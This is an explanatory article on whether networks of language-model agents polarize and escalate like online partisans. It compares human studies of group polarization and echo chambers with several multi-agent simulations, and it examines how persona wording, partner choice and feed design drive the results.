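# Do interacting language model agents escalate and polarize like online partisans?

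## What escalation and polarization mean, among people online and among agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. A language model agent is a language model run in a loop by other software. The software gives the model instructions, a record of what has happened so far and a list of permitted actions, then carries out the action the model picks and shows it the result. Researchers put many agents together to imitate a town, a market or a social media platform, and companies do so to divide up work. Because the models learned to write from human text, much of it from the internet, a group of agents might form hostile camps and answer each message with a harsher one, as people do online.

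### How agents are set up to interact

Most of these experiments start by giving each agent a persona, a written identity in its instructions. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) based its personas on the American National Election Studies, a large survey of US voters, by turning each answer into a sentence addressed to the model. One persona describes a married, 32-year-old Californian data analyst who likes wine tasting and podcasts, is a strong Democrat, voted for Joe Biden, loves scientists and hates the National Rifle Association. Each persona is said to love anything the respondent rated 90 or more out of 100 and hate anything rated 10 or below.

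In older simulations of social life, known as agent-based models, a programmer set a number for exactly how strong homophily was, meaning the tendency to link to and talk with people like oneself. A persona replaces that number with a sentence, and how much the sentence affects the agent's behavior depends on the language model. Surveys often supply the opinions in a persona, but they don't record how much people care about them, so an opinion the respondent gave in passing can become an instruction the agent always follows.

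The simplest way to connect two agents is to let them take turns. The software adds each agent's message to a transcript that both agents read. When the transcript gets too long, the software keeps only the latest part or a summary, so the experimenter decides how long an insult stays in memory.

A simulated platform also needs a feed. On the platform that Michailidis and colleagues used, an agent sees ten posts at a time and can repost one, share a news headline with a comment, or do nothing. If it reposts, it sees the author's short biography and decides whether to follow that author, which changes what it will read later. *Agent-based Modeling* (2026) surveys simulations in which the language model makes and breaks the links, and others in which the network is fixed and a recommendation algorithm selects whom each agent hears. Agents on a fixed network cannot segregate themselves, even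 if they dislike each other.

### Four outcomes and how to measure them

"Polarization" and "escalation" between them cover at least four outcomes, which studies often run together.

Opinions may move to the extremes. An agent's opinion here is the answer it gives when the experimenter asks, commonly on a five-point scale from strong opposition (1) to strong support (5). The average answer can hide a split, because ten agents who all answer 3 have the same average as five who answer 1 and five who answer 5. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, distinguishes the two groups. It is 0 in the first and 4 in the second, the highest value the scale allows. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses variance this way and also measures the correlation between each agent's belief and the beliefs of its neighbors. A high correlation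 is one sign of an echo chamber, a part of the network where agents hear mostly views like their own.

Camps may also stop linking to each other. The E-I index measures this by comparing external links (EL), which join members of different camps, with internal links (IL), which join members of the same camp:

E-I = (EL − IL) / (EL + IL)

With 20 links within camps and 5 between them, the index is (5 − 20) / 25 = −0.6. It ranges from −1, when no links cross between camps, to +1, when all of them do. Michailidis and colleagues cite a study of about 4,000 US legislators on Twitter, 21.5% of whose connections crossed party lines, which gives an index of about −0.57. The index also depends on the sizes of the camps. If one camp holds 90% of a large population and members link at random, only 18% of links will cross and the index will be −0.64, even though nobody prefers their own side.

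Dislike of the other side is a separate matter from disagreement with it. Political scientists call it affective polarization and usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The gap is the rating of one's own party minus the rating of the other:

Gap = T(in) − T(out)

Someone who rates their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55. Experimenters can ask an agent for the same ratings. The agent's gap measures what the model writes when playing a partisan, and using it doesn't require assuming that the model feels anything.

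Finally, acts or words may become harsher. An escalation ladder ranks possible moves from mildest to most severe. For two agents in an argument, the rungs might be polite disagreement, sarcasm, insult and threats. For agents playing governments, they might range from a diplomatic protest through sanctions to a nuclear strike. The experimenter assigns each move to a rung and checks whether each side answers with a higher one than it received, as people do when a dispute makes both sides angrier. A conversation that scores 2, 3, 5, 6 escalates, while one that scores 5, 5, 5, 5 is hostile from the start, more likely because of the agents' instructions than because of the exchange. Since the rungs are only ranks, the step from 5 to 6 may be far more serious than the step from 2 to 3, so an average score may be misleading.

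### What human partisans do

Group polarization is the finding that discussion moves a group further in the direction it already leaned. Sunstein (2000) drew lawyers' attention to this pattern, which they had largely overlooked, and Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested it on 63 citizens of Colorado. Groups from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs separately discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Views became more alike within the groups and further apart between the two cities. The shift also appeared in anonymous statements, which suggests that people weren't only trying to impress the others in their group.

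Discussion in politically mixed groups can have the opposite effect. America in One Room brought more than 500 registered voters together for a long weekend to deliberate on five national issues. According to Stanford News (2021), Democrats and Republicans moved closer on 22 of the 26 policy proposals that had sharply divided them, and significantly closer on 19. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* also reports large decreases in affective polarization. Sunstein had already noticed that the deliberative groups run by the political scientist James Fishkin did not systematically polarize, and attributed this to the setting, in which participants receive materials presenting the competing claims. The participants and their reading materials seem to matter at least as much as the discussion itself, and in a simulation the experimenter chooses both.

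The evidence for homophily is fairly solid. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* reports a field experiment with about 2,000 Twitter users, who were 4.8 percentage points less likely to follow back a bot of the opposing party than one of their own. This gap did not differ between Democrats and Republicans.

Echo chambers are harder to define. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covered 129 studies and found that the evidence for echo chambers depends on how researchers define and measure them. The best exposure data come from *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), which used records for all active adult US Facebook users in 2020. The median user got 50.4% of what they saw from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side.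 Some users were in echo chambers but most were not, since only about a fifth got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

Nyhan and colleagues then cut like-minded content by about a third for some of 23,377 consenting Facebook users, over three months around the presidential election. The cut had no measurable effect on any of eight attitude measures, including ideological extremity and affective polarization, and the experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Like-minded content may still have polarized people who had already used Facebook for years, and three months of a somewhat different feed may not undo that.

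A backfire effect is a move away from an opposing view after hearing it. The best-known evidence for one online comes from Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. They surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week, then offered a random selection of them $11 to follow a bot for a month. The bot retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organizations and other prominent accounts on the opposing side. Republicans assigned to the liberal bot became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. The estimate rose to 0.60 among those who could answer every question about the bot's messages, though that group had only 53 people. Democrats became very slightly more liberal, but the change was indistinguishable from zero.

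Bail and colleagues warned against reading this as a general law. They had paid people to read the messages, could not identify the mechanism, and had shown participants only messages from elites, who are more polarized than ordinary voters, though people's attention may drift to extreme opponents even without such a bot. Later work has mostly failed to find this backfire effect. In *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2022) tried to create conditions in which it should appear. For twelve days, they paid liberals to read sites like Breitbart and conservatives to read sites like Mother Jones. Participants' policy views did not become more extreme, and their hostility towards the other party did not rise. Casas and colleagues also cite three experiments by Guess and Coppock that found no backfire, and a Facebook experiment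 by Levy in which news from the other side reduced affective polarization but did not change policy views.

Levy's result shows that affective polarization can change without a change in political views, and a more recent experiment found the reverse. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 users of X, formerly Twitter, to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations but had no significant effect on affective polarization. Switching it off changed neither.

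The amount of hostile content in a feed may affect partisan hostility more than the feed's ideological mix does. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a language model to move posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes up or down the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days, which affected how the users felt about the other party. An expert comment published by Science Media Centre Spain likewise says that changing the ideological mix often does little, while changing the amount of animosity has a measurable effect. Such feelings are hard to shift for long, however. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) pooled 77 treatments meant to reduce partisan animosity and found an average shift of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, which faded within two weeks.

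People do prefer their own side, and like-minded groups do become more extreme as they talk. But backfire, in which an opposing argument hardens someone's view, seems to be an exception. The popular picture of online partisans, who hear only from the like-minded and harden their views whenever someone disagrees, is therefore about half right. Agents that hardened their views after every opposing argument would resemble that picture more than they resembled real people.

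### Two comparisons that a result has to survive

Suppose a few hundred agents with partisan personas post at each other for a simulated week and end with an average thermometer gap of 70 points. To find out whether the posting caused the gap, the experimenter has to ask the same agents the same questions without showing them any other agents' messages, keeping the model, the personas and the number of questions unchanged. If the gap is 68 points without those messages, the week of argument added 2 points. A further run, in which the agents interact without assigned political identities, shows how much the personas contributed. If the gap in that run is 5 points, most of the hostility came from the personas. An experiment that omits these runs may only be measuring the effect of its own instructions.

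Real simulations do go wrong in this way. Michailidis and colleagues gave their agents a polarization questionnaire before the simulated platform started. With full personas, the thermometer gap was already about 15 points wider than among the survey respondents the agents were meant to represent. Deleting the love and hate statements was enough to bring the gap close to the respondents' own. They did not delete all political content, because that would have reduced polarization trivially. Removing statements a layer at a time is more informative than a single comparison with a blank persona, because it shows which statements widen the gap.

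The timing of a change can also show whether agents caused it by influencing one another. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, pair every run with a baseline that lacks one sentence in each agent's persona but is otherwise identical. In one of their simulations, sixteen agents in changing groups of four decided how many credits to pay into a common pot, and saw what their group had paid only after each round. Adding a sentence telling agents that they tend to do what people around them were doing raised the average payment by 1.76 credits, from a baseline of 5.93. The increase was already there in the first round, before any agent had seen what the others paid, so it did not start with cooperation spreading from one agent to the next, as the higher average might suggest.

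Liu and colleagues used the same method to test for group polarization. They had four agents start at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3 and discuss a question until they agreed. A human group that leaned positive at the start might be expected to end up more positive. Over 24 baseline runs, the agents' average moved by only −0.09, and in 21 of the runs it finished between 1 and 2. When the agents were told to say what they really thought, they produced two and a half times as much discussion, but their ratings still ended near the same middle. This is one small setting with three models, but the agents settled on a compromise, whereas the Colorado citizens had moved towards the extremes.

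Experimenters can build the result into a simulation through the starting network and the feed, as well as through personas. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a network of 100 agents in which a modest increase in like-minded links at the start was enough to turn mostly cross-group contact into something close to an echo chamber. A larger feed strengthened the pattern. Some dependence on these settings is expected, since real networks differ in the same ways, but it means that the starting links and the feed must stay the same in every run being compared. In one set-up in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, the feed shows agents only neighbors who already agree with them, so much of the echo chamber exists before any agent posts.

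## A thousand agents that choose whom to talk to

Unlike people on social media, agents on a fixed network can't unfollow anyone who annoys them. In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) let 1,000 agents choose their own partners while they argued about US politics. Most agents moved away from the middle and formed a left-wing camp and a right-wing camp. The researchers concluded that agents who interact freely polarize much as humans do. Other researchers have connected agents in networks and seen them come to agree.

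### How a round works

Each simulation covers one of three issues: which party to support, gun control or a ban on abortion. An agent holds one of five opinions, numbered from −2 (left) through 0 (neutral) to +2 (right). At the start, 40% of agents are neutral, 20% are on each moderate side and 10% are at each end, which is roughly a bell curve. Each agent starts with an opinion and about four contacts, but no age, job or personality. In the main runs, GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, generated all their messages.

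Each round starts with self-expression, in which the model is prompted for a tweet "to persuade yourself" and writes a post of about 50 words supporting the agent's current opinion. This post serves as the agent's memory.

The agent then decides whether to keep a contact. The model sees the opinions and posts of both agents and answers "Would you enjoy continue sharing your thoughts with that person?" If the answer is no, the software supplies a random replacement. Agents can't search the network for allies.

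In the next step, persuasion, the model receives the partner's post and earlier messages and outputs whether the agent wants to interact with this friend or persuade them. If so, the model writes about 50 more words arguing for the agent's view.

Finally, the agent reads the messages from all its contacts and updates its opinion. In response to a prompt about whether it has been "persuaded to decide your tendency", the model picks one of the five opinions and gives reasons. Those reasons become the agent's post in the next round.

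### Two camps

The share of neutral agents fell from 40% to 22.5% on party support, 0.4% on gun control and 5.1% on abortion. Interactions between agents in the same camp rose to between 48.5% and 88.3% of the total, depending on the issue.

Some of that rise would occur even if agents paired at random, because fewer of them remain neutral. With 40% of agents neutral and 30% in each camp, random pairing would put about 18% of interactions inside a camp, which is close to where the simulations began. With no neutral agents, it would put 50% there if the camps were equal and 68% if they were split 80-20. Modularity is a better guide because it compares the links inside communities with the number expected by chance. It passed 0.3, a common threshold for a clear division, on gun control and abortion but not on party support.

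The agents' exposure to their own side was roughly comparable to that of Facebook users. The median agent had 48.2% of its interactions with like-minded agents, close to the 50.4% that Nyhan and colleagues measured on Facebook. About 29% of agents had more than three quarters of their interactions with their own side, compared with about a fifth of Facebook users.

Contact with more extreme members of their own camp made agents more extreme, which resembles group polarization in humans. Contact with the other camp could also do this, but this backfire effect appeared in only 0.82% to 2.12% of agents. Piao and colleagues also asked agents to rate one another from 1 to 5. Agents rated opponents lowest and sometimes called them "rigid" or "opinionated", though most descriptions of other agents were positive.

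The effect of partner choice is clearest in two control runs that removed it. In one, agents always talked to random partners, and in the other they kept their initial contacts. In both, one camp ended up with about 75% of the agents, rather than two balanced camps forming. A likely reason is that an outnumbered agent that can't leave keeps hearing the majority's arguments until it gives way, whereas one that can leave eventually finds allies, so the smaller camp survives.

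A test of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, supports the same conclusion. At a temperature of 0.5, agents changed 1.32% of their links per round, less than half the rate at the standard setting of 1.0. They also clustered less, and their opinions became less extreme.

### The leftward drift and the consistency check

In the first runs, the left camp was larger than the right. To find out why, Piao and colleagues paired agents who already held the same opinion and had one of them argue for it. Neither agent had a reason to switch sides, but right-leaning agents sometimes moved to the left after a single exchange, while left-leaning agents never moved to the right. The model often failed to stay in character; for example, one supposedly neutral agent declared that it strongly supported the Democratic Party.

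NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes a similar drift. When its members and colleagues had agents with the same view on a polarizing topic discuss it, the agents moved away from that view, often towards liberal positions. Tests of the same models in isolation did not detect the bias. But when Piao and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3, the imbalance favored the right. *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) also reports that discussing political statements often moved groups to the right.

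To correct the drift, Piao and colleagues added a step they call self-regulation. After writing a post, the model checks whether the agent's assigned opinion is recognizable from it. After writing a message to a friend, it checks whether the message is persuasive enough. After updating an opinion, it checks whether the new opinion is "plausible and valid" given the old one and the messages received. If a check fails, the model tries again, and if it reaches the retry limit without passing, the agent skips that step.

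This reduced the inconsistency by 9.4% to 52.2%, depending on the issue, and the two camps became about equal in size. Piao and colleagues take this as evidence that the model's political bias does not cause the polarization. They are probably right, since the uncorrected agents also split at about the same speed.

The balance between the camps is less convincing. More than 60% of opinion updates failed the check at least once, and updates on party support took more than four retries on average. The prompt describes the new opinion as a change of standpoint and asks the model to reconsider it, and agents that have to defend each change are likely to change less. The check therefore removes some errors by making agents more resistant to change, which could help keep the two camps apart.

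### Five attempts to undo the split

Piao and colleagues then tried to depolarize a network that had already split over party support. They applied each of five interventions from round 35 to round 40. Their measure of polarization is the average distance from neutral:

P = Σ |k| × f(k)

Here k is an opinion from −2 to +2 and f(k) is the share of agents who hold it. The starting distribution scores 0.8 and the maximum is 2. The measure shows how extreme the agents are, but not whether they disagree. A population entirely on the far left has zero variance but scores 2, the same as one split evenly between the two ends.

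The largest reduction, 11.8%, came from telling agents, when they updated their opinions, that they did not have confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. This mostly increased the number of moderates.

A neutral influencer, which sent neutral messages to every agent and whose own opinion could not change, reduced polarization by 8.8%. It could send each agent up to two messages a round, and agents began with about four contacts, so it may have supplied as much as a third of what some agents read. That is more reach than most real news outlets have. In separate experiments with 100 agents, neutral influencers reduced polarization by 28.2%, while partisan influencers, split evenly between the two sides, increased it.

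Showing agents only messages from moderate opponents lowered polarization by about 2%. Giving them random partners also lowered it somewhat, but only the right camp moved, which fits the earlier control run in which one side took over.

The fifth intervention was an instruction to agents to seek out people with diverse opinions. It had little effect because an agent gets a new partner only by rejecting an old one. Agents that were happy to talk to anybody kept the like-minded contacts they already had, so the network stopped changing.

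A follow-up experiment on abortion tested the effect of willingness to listen separately from that of exposure to opposing views. Piao and colleagues showed agents a fictitious study linking open-mindedness to success in life and asked them to explain the link, a method borrowed from research on humans. This alone reduced polarization by about 1%, which was not statistically significant. Polarization did fall significantly among agents who read the study and then heard only from the opposing camp, and it fell more than among agents who heard from the opposing camp without reading the study.

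These effects are small for such direct interventions. The most successful one tells the model how to update its opinion, so its effect partly reflects how well GPT-3.5 follows instructions. Because people can't be prompted this way, it is weak evidence about what would work on them.

### How free was the interaction?

The agents choose their partners freely, but the rest of the design gives them less freedom. The software assigns each agent an opinion, and the prompts have the agent defend it to itself and argue for it to others. An agent can decline to send a message, but it has no step for asking a question or changing the subject. It also knows nothing about its partner except the partner's opinion on the issue, so it can't choose a partner for the other reasons people keep friends they disagree with, such as a sense of humor or a family tie.

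The update prompt may also push agents away from neutrality. Asking whether someone has been "persuaded to decide your tendency" makes neutrality sound like a decision they have put off. This can't be the whole explanation, because the most agents stayed neutral on party support, where the neutral option is to have no tendency.

However, Piao and colleagues never told agents in the main runs to prefer their own camp, and the split still appeared after many changes to the set-up. It appeared with 2,000 agents, with several starting networks, and when 80% of agents began neutral, though it then took longer. It also appeared with GPT-4o, ChatGLM and Llama 3. The researchers left out Claude 3 because it responded only about 10% of the time on political issues. All of these models are old now, and newer ones may behave differently.

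The same procedure did not split the agents on every topic. When they discussed whether the Earth is flat, all of them strongly opposed the idea within ten rounds. Prompting agents to persuade each other is therefore not enough to create two camps.

The design lacks a run without messages. The pairs of like-minded agents come closest, but one agent in each pair still reads a persuasive message from the other. Without messages, some agents would probably move away from neutral anyway, as the neutral agent who backed the Democrats did. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Piao and colleagues make. The model and the prompts may account for much of the movement away from neutral, while the choice of partners determines whether the agents end up in one camp or two.

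### Networks in which agents agree

*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) also used GPT-3.5, so the model alone can't explain why its agents behaved differently. The ten agents had personas that included a political leaning, and their initial opinions were spread evenly from −2 to +2. At each of 100 steps, a randomly chosen agent wrote a tweet, and another read it and responded. All 15 topics were questions with known answers, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy or the September 11 attacks were an inside job.

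The agents mostly converged on the truth, whatever their personas. When the claim under discussion was false, their average opinion fell from 0 to −1.33 and the standard deviation fell from 1.49 to 0.60. Agents kept disagreeing only when the prompt gave them a strong confirmation bias, with the line "You will only believe information that supports your beliefs". With that instruction, the standard deviation ended at 1.24 for false claims and 1.52 for true ones. Chuang and colleagues describe this as fragmentation, but the agents were about as divided as when they started, so the instruction mostly preserved existing disagreement.

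Factual topics make agreement easier, but agents can also converge on questions without a right answer. In Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues' *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, a study from the Swiss university EPFL, 20 agents running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed topics such as bitcoin, euthanasia and veganism for 80 rounds. Each agent began for, against or neutral, and heard from the same neighbors throughout. Yazici and colleagues compared the results with the DeGroot model, a classic theory of consensus in which people repeatedly average the opinions around them:

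x_k(t) = Σ a_jk × x_j(t − 1)

Each agent k updates its opinion to a weighted average of its neighbors' previous opinions, where the weight a_jk is the trust k places in neighbor j. An agent can count as its own neighbor, and its trust weights add up to 1. In a connected network, all agents end up at the same weighted average of the starting opinions, with more weight on agents that are better placed in the network.

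The agents did converge. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of opinions about bitcoin fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1. The theory also predicted the speed well. The time for disagreement to halve should be

t½ = ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of trust weights, a number that is closer to 1 when the network is sparse or agents mostly trust themselves. At 0.8 disagreement halves in about 3 rounds, and at 0.9 in between 6 and 7.

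But the theory failed to predict the agents' final opinions. It classified them as for, neutral or against with 32% accuracy, no better than guessing. Agents drifted against bitcoin and in favor of veganism, even when most of them had started on the other side. The model's own leanings strongly influenced which position the agents agreed on, and the network determined how fast they reached it.

This consensus was also partly built into the prompts, which told agents to give their own opinion a weight of 60% or 80% and divide the rest equally among their neighbors. That is close to telling them to average. Without these numbers, the final standard deviation of opinions doubled from 0.083 to 0.165. That is still fairly low, so the instruction strengthened the agreement but was not its only cause.

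*Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) removed persuasion altogether. Its framework, CoevolveSim, places 48 agents on a fixed network and asks them whether statements about medicines are correct, for example that terbutaline treats asthma. For ten rounds, each agent sees only its neighbors' professional roles and how many of them agree, disagree or are unsure. Across 2,560 runs, role labels such as "mathematician" changed how individual agents revised their beliefs but had little effect on the level of agreement in the group. Replacing some of the agents' models with ones trained in fields such as medicine or chemistry had a large effect. In an earlier set of 1,280 runs, this replacement more than doubled the shift in consensus, while the structure of the network hardly mattered.

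In CoevolveSim, agents with the same model and the same role give identical answers from the start, so it is not a straightforward case of agents reaching agreement by talking. It suggests that a population made from one model is less varied than its size implies, which also applies to Piao and colleagues' 1,000 agents.

| Study | Agents | Topics | Partners | What agents receive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
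| Piao and colleagues | 1,000, GPT-3.5 | Contested US politics | Agents keep or reject them | Messages meant to persuade | Two camps |
| Chuang and colleagues | 10, GPT-3.5 | Questions with a known answer | Random at each step | Tweets | Agreement, mostly on the truth |
| Yazici and colleagues | 20, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Debatable topics | Fixed | Statements, with set trust weights | Agreement that depends on the topic |
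| Savcisens and colleagues | 48, Llama 3 models | Medical statements | Fixed | Counts of neighbors' views | Depends on the mix of models |

Of the differences between the studies, partner choice best explains their conflicting results. Agents in the other three studies could not stop talking to a partner, and when Piao and colleagues took that ability away from their own agents, one camp came to dominate. Their random-partner run resembles Chuang and colleagues' design, and their fixed network resembles the one in the EPFL study.

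The topic also matters, since agents that could choose whom to talk to still agreed that the Earth is round. Two lasting camps seem to form only when the model will argue either side of a question and agents can avoid their opponents. Even then, agents may not polarize. Zou studied more than 10,000 communities of agents and found indifference, polarization and consensus among them. Attraction between agents was generally stronger than repulsion.

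Group size is harder to rule out. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes a group as large as Piao and colleagues' that came to agree on one of two meaningless options, so large groups don't always split. But *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, 2026) reports that adding agents can strengthen or even reverse the preferences of individual models, and that the effect isn't proportional to the number added. The most direct test would be to let the EPFL agents reject their neighbors while keeping the model, topics and group size the same. If they then split over bitcoin, partner choice would be the cause.

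## A simulated social network and the effect of the agents' written identities

Piao and colleagues' thousand agents had no age, job or voting record. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, gave their agents all three and put them on a very simple social media platform. The agents segregated almost completely by party, and the researchers suggested that the basic design of social media caused this. The following year, Törnberg and two other colleagues reran the platform with a few sentences deleted from the agents' personas, and most of the segregation disappeared.

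### Five hundred agents and a simple feed

The 500 personas came from respondents to the American National Election Studies, and a language model added an occupation and hobbies to each. At each of 10,000 steps, the software picked an agent at random. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then decided whether the agent would repost something from its feed or write a post about one of ten news headlines. Agents could also follow the authors of posts they saw.

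The feed contained ten posts, five from accounts the agent followed and five from strangers whose posts had many reposts. Picking strangers' posts by popularity is a simple recommendation algorithm, although Larooij and Törnberg describe the platform as having none. Only one of their later tests removed this selection by popularity.

The agents mostly followed members of their own party, one of three problems in the simulation that critics often associate with real platforms. The E-I index averaged −0.84 over five runs, meaning that about 8% of links among partisan agents crossed party lines, compared with 21.5% among the US legislators on Twitter.

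Attention was also very unequal. The average agent had about 7 followers, while the most popular had about 203. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all accounts have equal shares and close to 1 when one account has nearly everything, was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts.

Finally, agents that were more partisan attracted slightly more followers and reposts. Larooij and Törnberg link this to the "social media prism", the sociologist Chris Bail's name for the way platforms make politics look more extreme than it is. But the correlations were only 0.11 for followers and 0.09 for reposts, and both were close to zero in one of the five runs. A correlation of 0.11 means that partisanship accounts for about 1% of the variation in follower numbers.

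Larooij and Törnberg attributed all three problems to a feedback loop. Reposts spread a message and also introduce agents to new accounts, so they gradually build the network. If agents repost partisan material, partisan accounts gain followers, whose feeds then contain more partisan material to repost. The loop requires only posting, reposting and following, which nearly every platform has. They therefore suggested that the problems may lie in the architecture of social media, and that adjusting the feed would not be enough to solve them.

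### Six changes to the platform

They reached this view partly because they had tested six reforms that other researchers had proposed. They ran each one five times, in a stronger form than a company would likely adopt.

| Change | Links across party lines | Inequality of attention | Advantage of partisan agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts in order of time | No improvement | Much lower | Larger |
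| Favor posts with few reposts | No measurable change | Lower | No measurable change |
| Favor posts from the other party | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Favor posts that score high for empathy and reasoning | Slightly more | Slightly higher | Much smaller |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Hide biographies | Little change | Slightly higher | Little change |

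Showing posts in chronological order reduced inequality the most. The Gini coefficient fell to 0.51 for followers and 0.73 for reposts, and the most popular agent had 56 followers instead of 203, because popular posts no longer got extra exposure. However, partisan agents' advantage grew. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more in an unfiltered feed.

A feed that favors empathetic and well-reasoned posts is a form of "bridging" algorithm, a type Törnberg had already simulated in 2023. This reform was the only one that noticeably increased the share of links between the parties, from about 8% to 13% (the E-I index rose from −0.84 to −0.74). But one of the five runs on the unmodified platform also reached −0.74. The reform also concentrated attention on the few posts with high scores.

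Hiding follower and repost counts made agents less selective. They followed an author at 81.5% of opportunities, up from 73.6%, but still mostly chose their own party. Showing agents more posts from the other party did not help either, because they kept engaging with posts from their own.

Larooij and Törnberg treated these effects as upper bounds on what the reforms could achieve on a real platform, because they had applied the reforms so strongly. The bounds hold only if the agents are no more partisan than real users. An agent whose persona includes hatred of the other party will probably not follow that party's members, whatever its feed shows. None of the six reforms changed the personas, and hiding biographies only limited what agents could read about each other.

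### Segregation without a platform

Earlier evidence suggested that language models exaggerate how much people prefer friends from their own party. Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, had models create friendship networks without any posts or feeds. They wrote 50 personas that gave only gender, age, race or ethnicity, religion and party. The model took on one persona at a time and picked friends from a list of the others. In some runs, the list also showed who was already friends with whom.

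The main results came from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its networks resembled real friendship networks in measures such as the number of links and how often two friends of the same person were also friends with each other. But they had far too few links between the parties. Such links were 82% rarer than they would be if people chose friends at random, or 66% rarer when the model could see existing friendships. Halberstam and Knight found that they were 47% rarer among Twitter users who follow politicians, and those users are probably more partisan than most. With GPT-4o and the larger of two Llama 3.1 models, no links crossed party lines.

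If the two parties are about the same size, cross-party links that are 82% rarer than chance make up about 9% of all links, almost the same as the 8% on Larooij and Törnberg's platform. A model can therefore produce this much segregation in one step from a list of labels, without the feedback loop between reposting and following, though that loop might add to it.

Chang and colleagues also checked whether the effect of party was due to some other trait correlated with it. When they shuffled the traits among the personas, so that party was no longer correlated with race or religion, party still had the strongest effect on friendships. When they had the model give reasons for its choices, the reasons included party 86.7% of the time and religion, the next most common reason, 43.0% of the time. These explanations match the networks, although models' explanations of their choices aren't always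 accurate.

To see whether a richer persona would make party less important, Chang and colleagues had the model write interests for each one. The model gave "social justice" as an interest to 62.5% of Democrats and 0.2% of Republicans, and "conservative politics" to 41.6% of Republicans and no Democrats. The interests largely duplicated party affiliation, and political homophily remained as strong as before. The researchers suspect that the models learned this from polarized material in their training data, but they did not test the idea.

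### Removing the partisan sentences

Michailidis and colleagues tested how much the personas contributed to the segregation on Larooij and Törnberg's platform. They ran 500 agents for 5,000 steps, ten times in each condition, using four models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral. They used only 200 agents and 2,000 steps for the newest model, GPT-5.4-mini, because it was expensive. The figures below come from GPT-4o-mini with a feed that favors posts from the other party, but the pattern was similar with the other models and with a chronological feed.

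They removed partisan statements from the personas in three stages: first the lists of what the agent loves and hates, then also its party identity, such as "You are a strong Democrat", and finally its 2020 vote. After all three, an agent still had a political outlook. Its persona might include "You consider yourself slightly liberal" and the problems it considered most important.

Removing the love and hate lists corrected the 15-point excess in the thermometer gap, but almost nothing else. With full personas, practically every Democratic agent described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and Republican agents described Democrats the same way. Agents gave the same answers without the lists, and became less hostile only when their party identity was removed too. Their answers about whether they would follow someone from the other party showed the same pattern. A researcher who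 checked only the thermometer would have concluded that removing the lists had made the personas realistic.

The platform results followed the same pattern. With full personas, almost no links crossed party lines, and removing the lists did not change this. Removing the party identity as well moved the network most of the way towards Twitter's level of mixing. It also weakened the tendency for more partisan agents to receive more reposts.

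The researchers also removed partisan statements from the agents' public biographies while keeping them in the agents' own instructions. This made little difference. Agents can still guess an author's politics from the post, but the result suggests that the agents' own instructions were the main cause of the segregation. It also helps explain why hiding biographies had so little effect in the 2025 experiment.

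No version of the personas matched all the human data. Republican agents came close to the legislators' 21.5% of links across party lines once their personas omitted the lists and party identity. Democratic agents came close only when their personas omitted their vote too, and by then the thermometer gap was smaller than in the survey. In the questionnaire, when personas had none of the three kinds of statement, 46.0% of Democratic agents and 22.4% of Republican agents would follow someone from the other party. Halberstam and Knight's figures for real users were 33% for liberals and 20% for conservatives. The difference between the agents' parties resembles the one in Halberstam and Knight's data, but field experiments on Twitter have found that Democrats and Republicans prefer their own side about equally.

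Some of the increase in mixing is automatic, because an agent can't favor its own party if its persona doesn't include a party. Most real voters know how they voted, so the personas with the fewest partisan statements aren't necessarily the most realistic. Michailidis and colleagues accept this, and recommend deleting statements to find out how much a result depends on them, rather than to find a correct persona.

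### Why a few sentences matter so much

They suggest the explanation is salience, meaning how much a topic is on someone's mind, which a persona made from survey answers leaves out. Someone might rate the National Rifle Association at 5 out of 100 and then not think about it for months. But the model's prompt says that the agent hates the organization every time the agent makes a decision, and models tend to write text that fits their prompt.

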